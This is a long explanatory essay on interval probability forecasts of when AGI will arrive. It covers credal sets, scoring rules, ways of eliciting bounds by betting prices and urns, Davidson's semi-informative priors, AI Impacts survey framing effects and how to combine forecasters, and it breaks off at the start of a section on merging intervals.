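# Interval probability forecasts for AI timelines: asking for them, scoring them and judging what they express

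## What a lower and an upper probability say about AI arrival dates

An interval probability forecast gives an event a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. In AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some defined level of capability, the event is usually the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a stated date. Philosophers and statisticians study such pairs of bounds under the name "imprecise probability". AI forecasts also use several other kinds of range that look the same but mean something else.

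A forecaster might give a probability of 10% to 40% that AGI, meaning an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, will arrive by the end of 2035. He doesn't endorse any single probability in that range, and 12%, 25% and 38% all remain open to him. He rejects every probability outside it, so he disagrees with a colleague who believes 5% and another who believes 60%. A colleague who believes 20% is being more precise than he is willing to be, but doesn't contradict him.

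When someone presses this forecaster for one number, he says 15%, but he may not have held that probability before he was asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes a belief that a person introspects badly from a belief that is itself indeterminate. If the forecaster introspects badly, he had a probability all along and the pressing helped him find it. If his belief is indeterminate, he had no single probability to find and produced 15% because somebody asked, which is one reason the method of asking matters. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who was concerned with the indeterminate case, writes in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* that refusing to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. Lyon (2015), in *Vague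 Credence*, rejects the common picture of a point probability as an interval whose two bounds coincide. He treats the precise and the imprecise model as describing two aspects of one, often vague, degree of belief. On that view, a forecaster could presumably hold both 15% and 10% to 40% without confusion.

### The set behind the bounds

Formally, an interval forecast comes from a credal set, which is the set of probability distributions that the forecaster is unwilling to rule out. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion.

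A simple credal set reproduces the example. Suppose every committee member thinks that AGI, if it has not arrived yet, has the same chance h of arriving in each year from 2027 on. The probability of AGI by the end of 2035 is then 1 − (1 − h)⁹. Members disagree only about h, and their values run from 1.16% to 5.52% a year, which gives probabilities from 10% to 40%. The same values of h give bounds of roughly 5% and 20% for AGI by the end of 2030, and 20% and 66% for AGI by the end of 2045. The upper probability of an event is always one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the committee's bounds for AGI not existing by the end of 2035 are 60% and 90%.

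The bounds omit some of the information in the set. AGI by 2035 is also AGI by 2045, so nobody can coherently give 2045 a lower probability than 2035, and no committee member does. But someone who saw only "10% to 40% by 2035" and "20% to 66% by 2045" might think the forecaster allowed 40% for 2035 together with 25% for 2045.

The widest interval, 0% to 100%, is called vacuous because it rules nothing out. Suppose a new result in AI research is twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it does not. When each committee member updates by Bayes' rule, the interval of 10% to 40% becomes about 18% to 57%. The vacuous interval stays at 0% to 100% after any finite run of such results, because every final probability can be reached from some starting probability. Evidence can still narrow a nearly vacuous interval. If the evidence favoured early AGI by a factor of 1,000, a forecaster who started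 at 1% to 99% would end with a lower bound of about 91%.

The interval of 10% to 40% widened in that update, from 30 percentage points to 39, although the forecaster had learned something. So width does not measure how little evidence someone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an example in which the evidence is plentiful but conflicting, because one witness says a coin is biased towards heads and an equally reliable witness says it is biased towards tails.

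A credal set is meant to represent deep uncertainty, where the evidence does not single out one probability distribution. The usual example compares a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. A forecaster who must give one number will probably answer 50% for heads in both cases. With credal sets, he can answer exactly 50% for the fair coin and 0% to 100% for the other.

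### Five ranges that look alike

Here are five ranges that could all appear in one article about AGI. The examples are invented.

- "Between 10% and 40% that AGI exists by the end of 2035." This is an interval forecast. No outcome in 2035 can refute it, since arrival and non-arrival are both compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1. A long record could discredit the forecaster, for instance if 70 out of 100 comparable events to which he gave these bounds came true. So could the discovery that he had privately dismissed everything above 20%.
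- "An 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2031 and 2060." This is a date interval, a range of years that holds a stated probability. AGI in 2029 would fall outside it, and so would a world without AGI at the end of 2060. One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who expected to miss one time in five.
- "Forty engineers gave answers from 2% to 70% for AGI by 2035." The range describes a survey. It is wrong if someone recorded the answers badly, and misleading if the forty stand in for a profession they do not resemble. Each engineer may hold one exact probability, and the arrival of AGI has no bearing on whether the description is correct.
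- "With training compute growing by a factor of two to five a year, the model's probability of AGI by 2035 runs from 8% to 55%." This is the output range of a model under varied inputs. A rerun that gives other figures would show an error in the calculation. As a guide to the world the range fails if compute grows by a factor of seven, or if compute does not drive AI capability in the way the equations assume.
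- "Five chances in six that progress is slow and the probability of AGI by 2035 is 10%; one chance in six that progress is fast and the probability is 40%." Here the forecaster has a probability distribution over probabilities. He is wrong if he has weighted slow and fast progress badly, or if 10% and 40% are the wrong figures for those two cases.

The last example has the same end points as the interval forecast, but it implies a point forecast of 15% (5/6 × 10% + 1/6 × 40%), whether or not the forecaster states it.

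Writers on imprecise probability do not always distinguish one person's indecision from disagreement among several people or sources, and for some purposes they need not. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) calls a forecaster imprecise if a set of distributions expresses their true belief, as with a meteorologist who puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. The paper also lets such a set represent conflicting data sources, or the collective report of several forecasters who are each precise. The same mathematics applies in each case, but the set alone does not reveal anyone's state of mind. For example, a survey range of 2% to 70% is no evidence that any single engineer is undecided.

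A very wide date interval can come from one fully precise distribution, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts AGI (again using the 90%-of-knowledge-work definition) at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The middle half of that distribution covers eighteen years, but the post gives a single probability for each date, and its three figures imply slightly above 50% for the end of 2035.

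The width can be far greater than that. A single committee member from the credal set above, with a yearly chance of AGI of 1.79%, gives a probability of exactly 15% by the end of 2035 and could give an exact probability for any other year. This member's 80% date interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on either side, still spans more than a century, from late 2032 to the middle of 2154. The forecaster with the interval of 10% to 40% is uncertain about which distribution to use, and a range of years cannot show that unless he also gives bounds for its end points.

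### Scoring one number

The Brier score, a standard measure for point forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15% for AGI by the end of 2035 scores (1 − 0.15)² = 0.7225 if AGI arrives by then and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it does not.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, recount why the statistician Bruno de Finetti turned to this rule. He had first defined probabilities through bets, and worried that people would shade the prices they announced if they could guess what their opponent thought. A squared-error penalty involves no opponent. The forecaster's best policy is to report what he believes, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose he believes p and reports r. His expected score is

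p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

and multiplying out gives

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

His report r does not affect p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. He therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting honestly. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

For a forecaster who believes 15%, the expected scores are:

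| Reported probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1500 |
| 10% | 0.1300 |
| 15% | 0.1275 |
| 25% | 0.1375 |
| 40% | 0.1900 |

Some reasonable-looking penalties do not work this way. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same believer's expected penalty would be 0.15 + 0.7r. He would do best by reporting 0%, and a reader would conclude that he thought AGI by 2035 was impossible.

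The derivation starts from a single probability p that represents the forecaster's belief. A forecaster whose belief is the whole interval from 10% to 40% has no such p, and there is no simple way to extend the Brier score to an interval belief.

### What was the 95% about?

In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, who writes sceptically about near-term AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum, published a range whose interpretation depends heavily on what its bounds mean. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) had put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, on the view that general intelligence requires quick and efficient learning. She later found a better anchor in the 2016 US election, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave the independent candidate Evan McMullin a 1 in 5,000 chance. She thought AGI by the end of 2034 was significantly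 less likely than that, so below 0.02%, and added that her confidence interval was over 95%.

When someone asked Bouchard what she was 95% confident about, she said she was forecasting a range of 0.00% to 0.02%, and that if she made 100 similar predictions, more than 95 would have the "correct" range, though she left open what "correct" would mean. By then she also suspected that the probability was already supposed to express all the uncertainty.

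Nobody can observe whether a range is correct, because AGI either arrives by the end of 2034 or does not. A hundred similar predictions would hardly help. At 0.02% each, there is a 98% chance that none of them comes true, and at 0.1% each, the chance is still 90%. Another commenter tried to rescue the claim by imagining twenty batches of 10,000 predictions, with about one success per batch in nineteen of them, but thought this double-counted the uncertainty and that the whole statement would reduce to a single probability on the order of 0.001%.

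That figure is best read as a minimum. If the confidence is exactly 95%, the remaining 5% must lie above 0.02%, because no probability is below zero, and it contributes at least 0.05 × 0.02% = 0.001% to the average. It may contribute much more. If the 95% is spread evenly between 0.00% and 0.02%, and the other 5% is at a probability of 1%, the average is about 0.06%, three times Bouchard's printed upper bound.

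The general principle behind the reply is old. *Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 2013), which dates from 1987, shows that a joint distribution can always replace probabilities about probabilities. In the slow-or-fast example above, adding the probability of slow progress and AGI by 2035 (8.3%) to that of fast progress and AGI by 2035 (6.7%) gives 15%. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) goes further and concludes that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the representation of uncertainty.

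The arithmetic is sound, but it needs weights, and these are open to question. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) objects that a forecaster who is unsure of the distribution has little reason to be sure of the measure over distributions. A small error in the weights can change a decision as easily as a small error in the probability. titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* gives an extreme case. A cosmologist who has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a simulation about to be shut down spreads his belief evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude, from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ up to certainty. A journalist averages this and prints "1 in 230". A commenter replied that the cosmologist had chosen a bad distribution. The objection has some merit, since the answer depends heavily on where the range starts. Starting from 1 in 10⁵⁰ gives about 1 in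 115. But he chose the distribution only because the journalist insisted on numbers for "I don't know".

Bouchard had supplied no weights either. The commenter who proposed the reduction doubted that she believed 0.001%, and suggested she might have meant that she was 95% confident of ending up between 0.00% and 0.02% if she studied the question ten times longer. That is a claim about resilience, meaning how far a forecaster expects a point forecast to move with more thought or evidence, and she could test it by studying the question for that long. Bouchard replied that she meant only that the probability was well below 0.02%, and wasn't trying to pin down how far below. She decided it was simplest to state the probability without a confidence level, and edited her post.

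The forecaster who gives 10% to 40% has the same choice of meanings. If his bounds express resilience, his forecast is 15% and the bounds are his prediction of his own later opinion. If they summarise weights over slow and fast progress, he should give readers the weights, and the Brier score applies to the weighted average. If they are the extremes of a credal set, there are no weights to average with, so a reader who reports his view as the midpoint, 25%, attributes to him a forecast he never gave.

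## How to ask for the two bounds

Before asking for an interval forecast, an interviewer has to settle the event, the date and the source that will decide the outcome, and explain what the bounds mean. She then asks for the lower and upper bounds in separate questions. Afterwards she checks the answers against one another and writes down the forecaster's reason for each bound.

### Settling the event and the meaning

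The forecaster defines AGI as an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He has not said who decides which jobs count, or whether employers must be using the AI for them. The interviewer could specify a list of occupations and a test for each, and name a panel to rule by June 2036 on evidence up to the end of 2035.

Wording of this kind can move AI forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked 774 when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an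 occupation presumably consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but one difference they note is that the question about all occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other single occupations. The gap persisted in the next round, which the research group AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. A Hungarian news report on that round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

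Respondents to the HLMI question also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers are conditional. Suppose the forecaster made the same assumption when he gave his interval of 10% to 40%. If he gives such a disruption a 10% chance and thinks it would rule out AGI by 2035, his unconditional interval is 9% to 36%.

A loosely defined event can even lead a forecaster who is not undecided to report an interval. A researcher might believe exactly 10% under a strict reading of "able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs" and exactly 40% under a lenient one, and report 10% to 40%. She would give a single probability once the interviewer picked a reading, which is a good reason to define the event precisely before asking about the interval's width.

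The interviewer can also tell the forecaster what the bounds mean, for example that each marks the point beyond which he rejects every probability. Without such an instruction, people may use the width of the interval for other purposes. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) describes an experiment in which respondents answered survey questions with intervals, while the experimenters varied how much respondents knew, how clear the question was and how much the correct answer varied. When respondents gave the expected lifespans of different animal species, the widths of their intervals matched the real differences in range. So people can use width to convey information. But those widths described variation among animals, and the arrival of AGI by the end of 2035 is a single event, so the result does not show what someone means by a range of probabilities for it.

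Readers also need to know how much probability an interval is meant to contain. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes a one-sentence summary of the expert surveys that gives 2048 to 2103 as the most likely period for full automation to become possible. The range is probably better than a single median year, but readers can't tell from the summary whether it contains 50% or 90% of the probability.

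Even a single percentage can be unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to an update in *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported this as a plain probability and later restored the wording of the question. An expert who gave rapid progress no chance would still answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario.

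### Prices for a ticket

The interviewer does better to tie each bound to a choice the forecaster can imagine making, and to ask for the single probability last. If she just asks for the lowest and highest probability, a forecaster who has already said 15% may name two numbers slightly below and above it.

The statisticians C.A.B. Smith and Peter Walley defined the two bounds as betting prices. For a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and nothing otherwise, the lower bound is the highest price at which the forecaster would buy, and the upper bound is the lowest price at which he would sell. With an interval of 10% to 40%, he would buy at 10 cents or less, sell at 40 cents or more, and do neither in between.

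These prices follow from picturing his credal set as a committee. A member who assigns probability p expects to gain p − x dollars by buying at price x, so the member who assigns 10% objects to paying more than 10 cents. Selling at price y brings an expected gain of y − p dollars, so the member who assigns 40% objects to selling for less than 40 cents.

Prices give each bound a consequence. If someone claims a lower bound of 10% but would not pay 6 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2035, either his bound is too high or something other than probability is affecting the price. With AGI, at least two other things could affect it. Money paid today is tied up for nine years, and at 4% interest a payment of 10 cents in 2035 is worth about 7 cents now. A dollar may also have a different value in a world with AGI. Suppose no money changes hands until the end of 2035, and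 a dollar is worth half as much to the forecaster if AGI exists. His bounds of 10% and 40% then correspond to prices of about 5 and 25 cents.

A more serious problem is that the forecaster can gain by announcing prices further apart than his honest ones. Suppose he has to announce his prices before dealing with a potential buyer who believes 60%. At 40 cents the buyer takes a ticket, and the committee member who believes 40% expects to break even. At 55 cents the buyer still takes it, and the forecaster receives 15 cents more whether or not AGI arrives. He might ask too much and lose the sale, which the member who believes 10% would regret. But the member who believes 40% expected no profit from a sale at 40 cents, so by the cautious standard that set his honest price, the forecaster risks nothing by asking for more. The same reasoning leads him to announce a buying price below 10 cents.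 Anyone who reads his announced prices, perhaps 4 and 55 cents, will think he is far more undecided than he is.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, work out an extreme case in which a bookie announces prices, and then a gambler who already knows the outcome chooses which side to take and how much to stake. If the bookie must buy and sell at one price, he is certain to lose at any price strictly between 0 and 1. His best plan is to announce 0 if he thinks the event less likely than not, and 1 if he thinks it more likely. A forecaster who believed 15% would announce 0, and his audience would learn only that he thought the event less likely than not.

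If the bookie may announce separate buying and selling prices, he can avoid any loss by buying only at 0 and selling only at 1, though he cannot gain either. His interval is then vacuous, whatever he believes. It is less informative than the single price, which at least gave a direction.

The result depends on the bookie believing that the gambler knows the outcome. Nobody in 2026 knows whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035, so a betting game need not push the forecaster's bounds all the way to 0% and 100%. But a gambler who works at an AI company might know about an unreleased model, and a forecaster who suspects this has reason to add a margin on both sides. The interviewer could not separate that margin from the forecaster's indecision.

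She could remove the opponent by drawing the ticket's price at random after the forecaster has announced his two prices. He buys if the drawn price is at or below his buying price, and sells if it is at or above his selling price. Announcing a buying price of 5 cents would now only make him miss purchases that every committee member likes. But he also has a new reason to narrow the gap between his prices. Suppose every price from 0 to $1 is equally likely, and he announces 25 cents for both buying and selling instead of his honest 10 and 40. He adds purchases at an average of 17.5 cents and equally probable sales at an average of 32.5 cents. The ticket's value cancels out, so every committee member expects him to gain 2.25 cents by hiding his indecision. Schervish and colleagues turn from bets to forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, which needs no opponent but does need an assumption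 about how an undecided forecaster chooses.

### A lottery with a known chance

The interviewer can use an urn of 100 balls, some of them red, instead of prices. She asks the forecaster which is more likely, AGI by the end of 2035 or drawing a red ball in one draw. With 2 red balls, he picks AGI. She adds red balls until he can no longer say, which happens just above 10, and records 10% as the lower bound. She then starts again with 90 red balls, where he picks the urn, and removes them until he hesitates, just below 40, and records 40% as the upper bound. He says 15% when pressed for a single number, but with 15 red balls he has no clear answer.

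The forecaster has no opponent here and gains nothing by widening his interval. His answers also don't depend on how much he would value money after AGI, provided that the interviewer asks which event is more likely and doesn't offer real prizes. Real prizes would distort his answers, because the urn also pays out in worlds without AGI, where he values a dollar more.

The method doesn't penalize carelessness. The point where hesitation begins is vague, and a tired or polite forecaster may say "I can't tell" at 5 red balls. The starting point could also affect the bounds. It makes sense to repeat the exercise on another day with different starting points, and to treat a bound that moves from 10% to 20% as a poor measurement.

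Some people also prefer known odds to unknown ones even when their beliefs are precise. With prizes at stake, a forecaster who puts the probability of AGI arriving at exactly 15% might choose the urn as soon as it holds 12 red balls. If the ticket instead pays when AGI does *not* arrive, he might switch to the urn at 80 red balls, although he believes 85%. An interviewer who subtracted the second answer from 100% to get his upper bound would record 12% to 20%. She can detect the problem by recording "I can't tell" as a separate answer, because this forecaster switches sharply both times and is never in doubt about his choice.

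Giving forecasters a known chance for comparison can change their answers enormously when the probability is small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a survey that the institute published in 2023. When asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median respondent gave 5%. When the institute asked for a "1-in-X" chance and gave example odds for other events, the estimate fell by a factor of 750,000, to about 1 in 15 million. The urn question also supplies a known chance for comparison. The effect may be modest for a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 between 10% and 40%, but for someone who thinks it very unlikely, the choice between an urn of 100 balls and one of a million could determine the lower bound.

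### Varying the inputs of a model

A forecaster can also build a model of AI progress, decide which inputs he is unwilling to rule out, and use the lowest and highest probabilities the model produces from them as his bounds. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is a well-documented example. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. He estimates the probability that someone should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036 if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI yet.

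He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After n failures, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2). For the first year of AI research that means a chance of one half, which Davidson considers far too high. He replaces it with a first-trial probability of 1/N, so that after n failures the next year's chance is 1/(N + n). (This is the simplest version of his formula.) Multiplying the yearly chances of failure makes most of the terms cancel. With 65 failed years from 1956 to 2020 and 16 years still to come, the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is

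16 / (N + 80).

Laplace's N = 2 gives about 20%. Davidson prefers values of N from 100 to 1,000, which give probabilities from 9% down to 1.5%, with 4% for N = 300.

Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. In place of a calendar year, it can be a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI or in the computing power used to develop AI systems. Since he expected both to grow fast, many more trials fit into the years before 2036, and the 4% becomes 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. His overall estimates mix the three definitions and leave some weight for AGI being impossible:

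| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (one calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of serious AI research | 1956 | 1956 (weight 85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (weight 20%) or 2000 (80%) |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
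| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by the end of 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson calls the inputs behind both 1% and 18% plausible, but he also gives 8% as his own weighted average. He therefore seems to hold a point forecast and to use the range to show how far it moves under other assumptions. If someone accepted the same inputs but refused to weight them, 1% to 18% would be their interval forecast.

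The end points also depend on how the forecaster varies the inputs. The high column averages over several definitions of a trial. When Davidson counts only computing power, with a high first-trial probability and a start in 2000, he gets 28%. The end points also depend on which input values the forecaster admits. Davidson favours first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100, but says only that values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. When a trial is a calendar year, the favoured range gives 1.5% to 9% and the wider range gives 0.5% to 12%. The wider range is the right one for an interval forecast, because a value outside the favoured range has not been ruled out for that reason alone.

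A model is very useful because it shows the reasons for each bound. A critic who disagrees with the 18% can find the late starting date in the table, change it and rerun the calculation. If she had only a bare "40%", she would have to ask the forecaster how he got there. But choosing the model's inputs still takes judgement, and Davidson says he set the weights by intuition.

The range also covers only the uncertainty that the model represents. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that the framework arguably suits deep uncertainty, because it makes no claim about how much of the research needed for AGI is already complete. For the same reason, the framework leaves out evidence about how close AI systems have come. With calendar years and N = 300, the chance of AGI in the coming year falls from 1/365 for 2021 to 1/370 for 2026, regardless of what AI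 systems learned to do in between. Davidson presents his result as a starting point for updating on such evidence, so a forecaster who wants current bounds has to update on it for every admitted set of inputs.

### Checking the answers against one another

Suppose the interviewer has used the urn for three dates and has these answers:

| AGI by the end of | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
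| 2030 | 2% | 20% |
| 2035 | 10% | 40% |
| 2045 | 30% | 75% |

The forecaster gave the bounds for 2030 and 2045 directly. The members of the earlier committee all assumed a constant yearly chance, but these bounds need not fit that pattern. To be consistent with each other, the bounds in each column must not fall as the date moves later, and they don't.

Next she asks about the opposite event, "no AGI by the end of 2035", which, as before, must have bounds of 60% and 90%. If he gave 95% as its lower bound, he would pay 95 cents for a "no AGI" ticket and 10 cents for an AGI ticket, and so spend $1.05 on a pair that always pays $1. A lower bound of 65% would not lead to a certain loss, but it would still conflict with his table, because paying 65 cents for a "no AGI" ticket has the same result as selling an AGI ticket for 35 cents, and he had refused to sell below 40.

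Bounds are harder to work out for a period between two dates. For arrival in 2031 to 2035, the correct bounds from this table are 0% and 38%. One committee member may hold 10% for both 2030 and 2035, which leaves 0% for the years between. Another may hold 2% for 2030 and 40% for 2035, which leaves 38%. Subtracting the 2030 row from the 2035 row gives the wrong bounds, 8% (10 − 2) and 20% (40 − 20).

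The forecaster may find 0% absurd. He might say that if AGI has some chance of arriving by 2030 and some chance by 2045, then surely it has some chance of arriving between 2031 and 2035. He then has an opinion that the table does not contain, and the interviewer should ask for it. If he answers "at least 5%", she can rule out the member with 10% for both dates without changing any number in the table.

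An extra answer can also conflict with the earlier ones. Suppose he gives arrival from 2031 to 2035 a probability of at most 5%. The probability of arrival by 2035 can then be at most five points higher than the probability by 2030. His upper bound for 2030 is 20%, so his upper bound for 2035 cannot be more than 25%, yet he gave 40%. His lower bound of 10% for 2035 likewise implies at least 5% for 2030, where he gave 2%. The interviewer cannot work out from the arithmetic which answers he should change, and so has to show him the conflict and let him decide.

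Many readers want a median date, the point at which the probability reaches 50%. The upper bound is 40% at the end of 2035 and 75% at the end of 2045, so a straight line between them passes 50% in late 2038. The lower bound is still 30% at the end of 2045, so the median may fall anywhere from about 2038 to some time after 2045. The earlier date depends on the straight line. A committee member could hold 40% for the end of 2035 and 75% for the end of 2036, which would put that member's median in 2036. If the date matters, the interviewer should ask about the years between 2035 and 2045 instead of assuming a straight line.

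Once the numbers agree, she writes down his reason for each bound. The reason for the lower bound should explain why 5% is too low, and the reason for the upper bound should explain why 50% is too high. The forecaster might say he rules out 5% because AI systems already do a good part of many office jobs, and 50% because the remaining parts have taken longer to automate than he expected. The two reasons rest on different evidence, so later news may change one bound without changing the other. She should also ask whether he has rounded. A lower bound of 10% might stand for anything from 8% to 12%, and a forecaster who says "15%, give or take a couple of points" may only be describing how he rounds.

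### A probability for a year, or a year for a probability

The interviewer in these examples fixed the years and asked for probabilities. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that she would have gotten much shorter timelines if she had fixed the probabilities and asked for years.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues split their respondents at random. One half gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which according to AI Impacts were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Asking about fixed dates also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Portfolio's account of the newest round combines the two framings into one date for each milestone.

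Because respondents were split at random, the wording probably caused the difference. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent kept the same framing throughout, to reduce confusion, so the surveys cannot show whether any one person would have given contradictory answers to the two framings.

Imprecise beliefs might cause the gap. If someone with a credal set is asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, he might name the first year in which any distribution he takes seriously reaches 50%. If he is asked for the probability by a given year, he might give the lowest probability from any of those distributions. The forecaster in the table above would then name 2038 when asked for the year. When asked for probabilities, he would answer 10% for 2035 and 30% for 2045, which puts his median after 2045. The two medians would differ by at least seven years, although his beliefs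 were the same both times.

The mechanism can produce a gap in the right direction, but only under the assumption about which end of the interval people use for each question. If they gave cautious years and bold probabilities, the gap would run the other way. A weaker version of the idea is that people with imprecise beliefs pick some answer inside their interval, and the wording influences which one. That seems plausible, but it doesn't predict that asking about fixed years would give the later forecasts in all three surveys.

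Simpler explanations also apply to people with exact beliefs. For example, the numbers in the question may act as hints. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years makes 40 years seem like a normal wait, while asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that HLMI will almost certainly come. If hints are the cause, asking about 5, 10 and 20 years instead should make the fixed-year forecasts imply an earlier arrival.

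The analysis may also contribute to the difference between the two groups. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If a respondent gives HLMI 5% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40, the fitted curve reaches 50% only after about 120 years, although the respondent said nothing about dates beyond 40 years and may think HLMI will never arrive. Respondents in the other group named their 50% year themselves. One can check for an effect of curve fitting by comparing the share of fixed-year respondents who gave at least 50% at 20 years with the share of the others who put their 50% year within 20 years. Curve fitting cannot explain a difference between those two shares, because neither depends on a fitted curve.

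Rounding is a weaker explanation. If the yearly chance of HLMI is constant, a median of 17 years means a probability of 33% within 10 years and 56% within 20. A median of 34 years means 18% within 10 years and 33% within 20. Rounding to the nearest 10% changes an answer by at most five points, and it raises some answers and lowers others, so it is unlikely to produce gaps of 15 points or more.

The surveys don't show whether the gap comes from imprecise beliefs, hints or curve fitting, because nobody asked the respondents for bounds. The gap is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers hold imprecise beliefs. A better experiment would ask each researcher for an interval and, some weeks later, for a single answer in one of the two framings, chosen at random. If imprecision causes the gap, the gap should be larger among researchers who gave wider intervals and absent among those who gave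 exact probabilities.

An interviewer questioning a single forecaster can use both wordings. After filling in the table, she asks for the earliest year in which he could accept a 50% chance that AGI already exists. If he says 2032, he has accepted a chance of at least 50% for the end of 2035. His upper bound for that date in the table was 40%, so he has to change one of the two answers.

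## How to combine forecasters without hiding their disagreement

Suppose two panels of ten people each forecast whether AGI (an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs) will arrive by the end of 2035. In panel A, everyone holds an interval of 10% to 70% and says 40% when asked for a single number. In panel B, five people say 10%, five say 70%, and all are sure of their number. A newspaper could accurately report "40%, range 10% to 70%" for either panel.

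A reader should respond to the two panels differently. Panel A's members are all undecided in the same way, so interviewing more than one of them would add little, and more people like them would probably give the same interval of 10% to 70%. Only new evidence about AI will help. No one in panel B is undecided or believes 40%. The reader should talk to someone from each camp, check that both mean the same thing by AGI, and look for the claim that divides them.

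The camps in panel B probably also disagree about nearer-term events. Suppose the people at 70% give a 90% chance that AI agents will handle most customer-service work by the end of 2028, and the people at 10% give it a 20% chance. If it happens, a reader who began with equal trust in both camps should put about 82% of their trust in the first, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2). The same news would give no reason to trust one member of panel A more than another, because they presumably all gave the event the same probability.

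Some published forecasts give ambiguous ranges of this kind. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, gave a "39% (20% to 55%)" chance that the US would put more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026. A commenter on its blog quotes another of its forecasts, for the arrival of artificial superintelligence, as "2028 to 2050, with a median of medians of 2039". Readers can't tell from either line whether the range shows how much the forecasters disagreed or how uncertain a typical forecaster was.

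Even the 40% figure depends on the averaging method. Any sensible average gives 40% for panel A. For panel B, the ordinary mean gives 40%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 34%. AI Impacts gives the example of two people who say 1% and 10%. If the first lowers her answer to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The median can be even less stable. If one member of panel B switches from 10% to 70%, the mean rises from 40% to 46%, but the median rises from 40% to 70%.

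Real surveys can look a lot like panel B. In the 2023 survey's forecasts for the automation of every occupation, AI Impacts found a large cluster of probabilities near 0 and another near 1 for the years 2080 and 2100, with few respondents close to the average.

### Merging two intervals

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2035 a probability of 5% to 20%, and another gives it 15% to 50%. There are three simple ways to merge these intervals.

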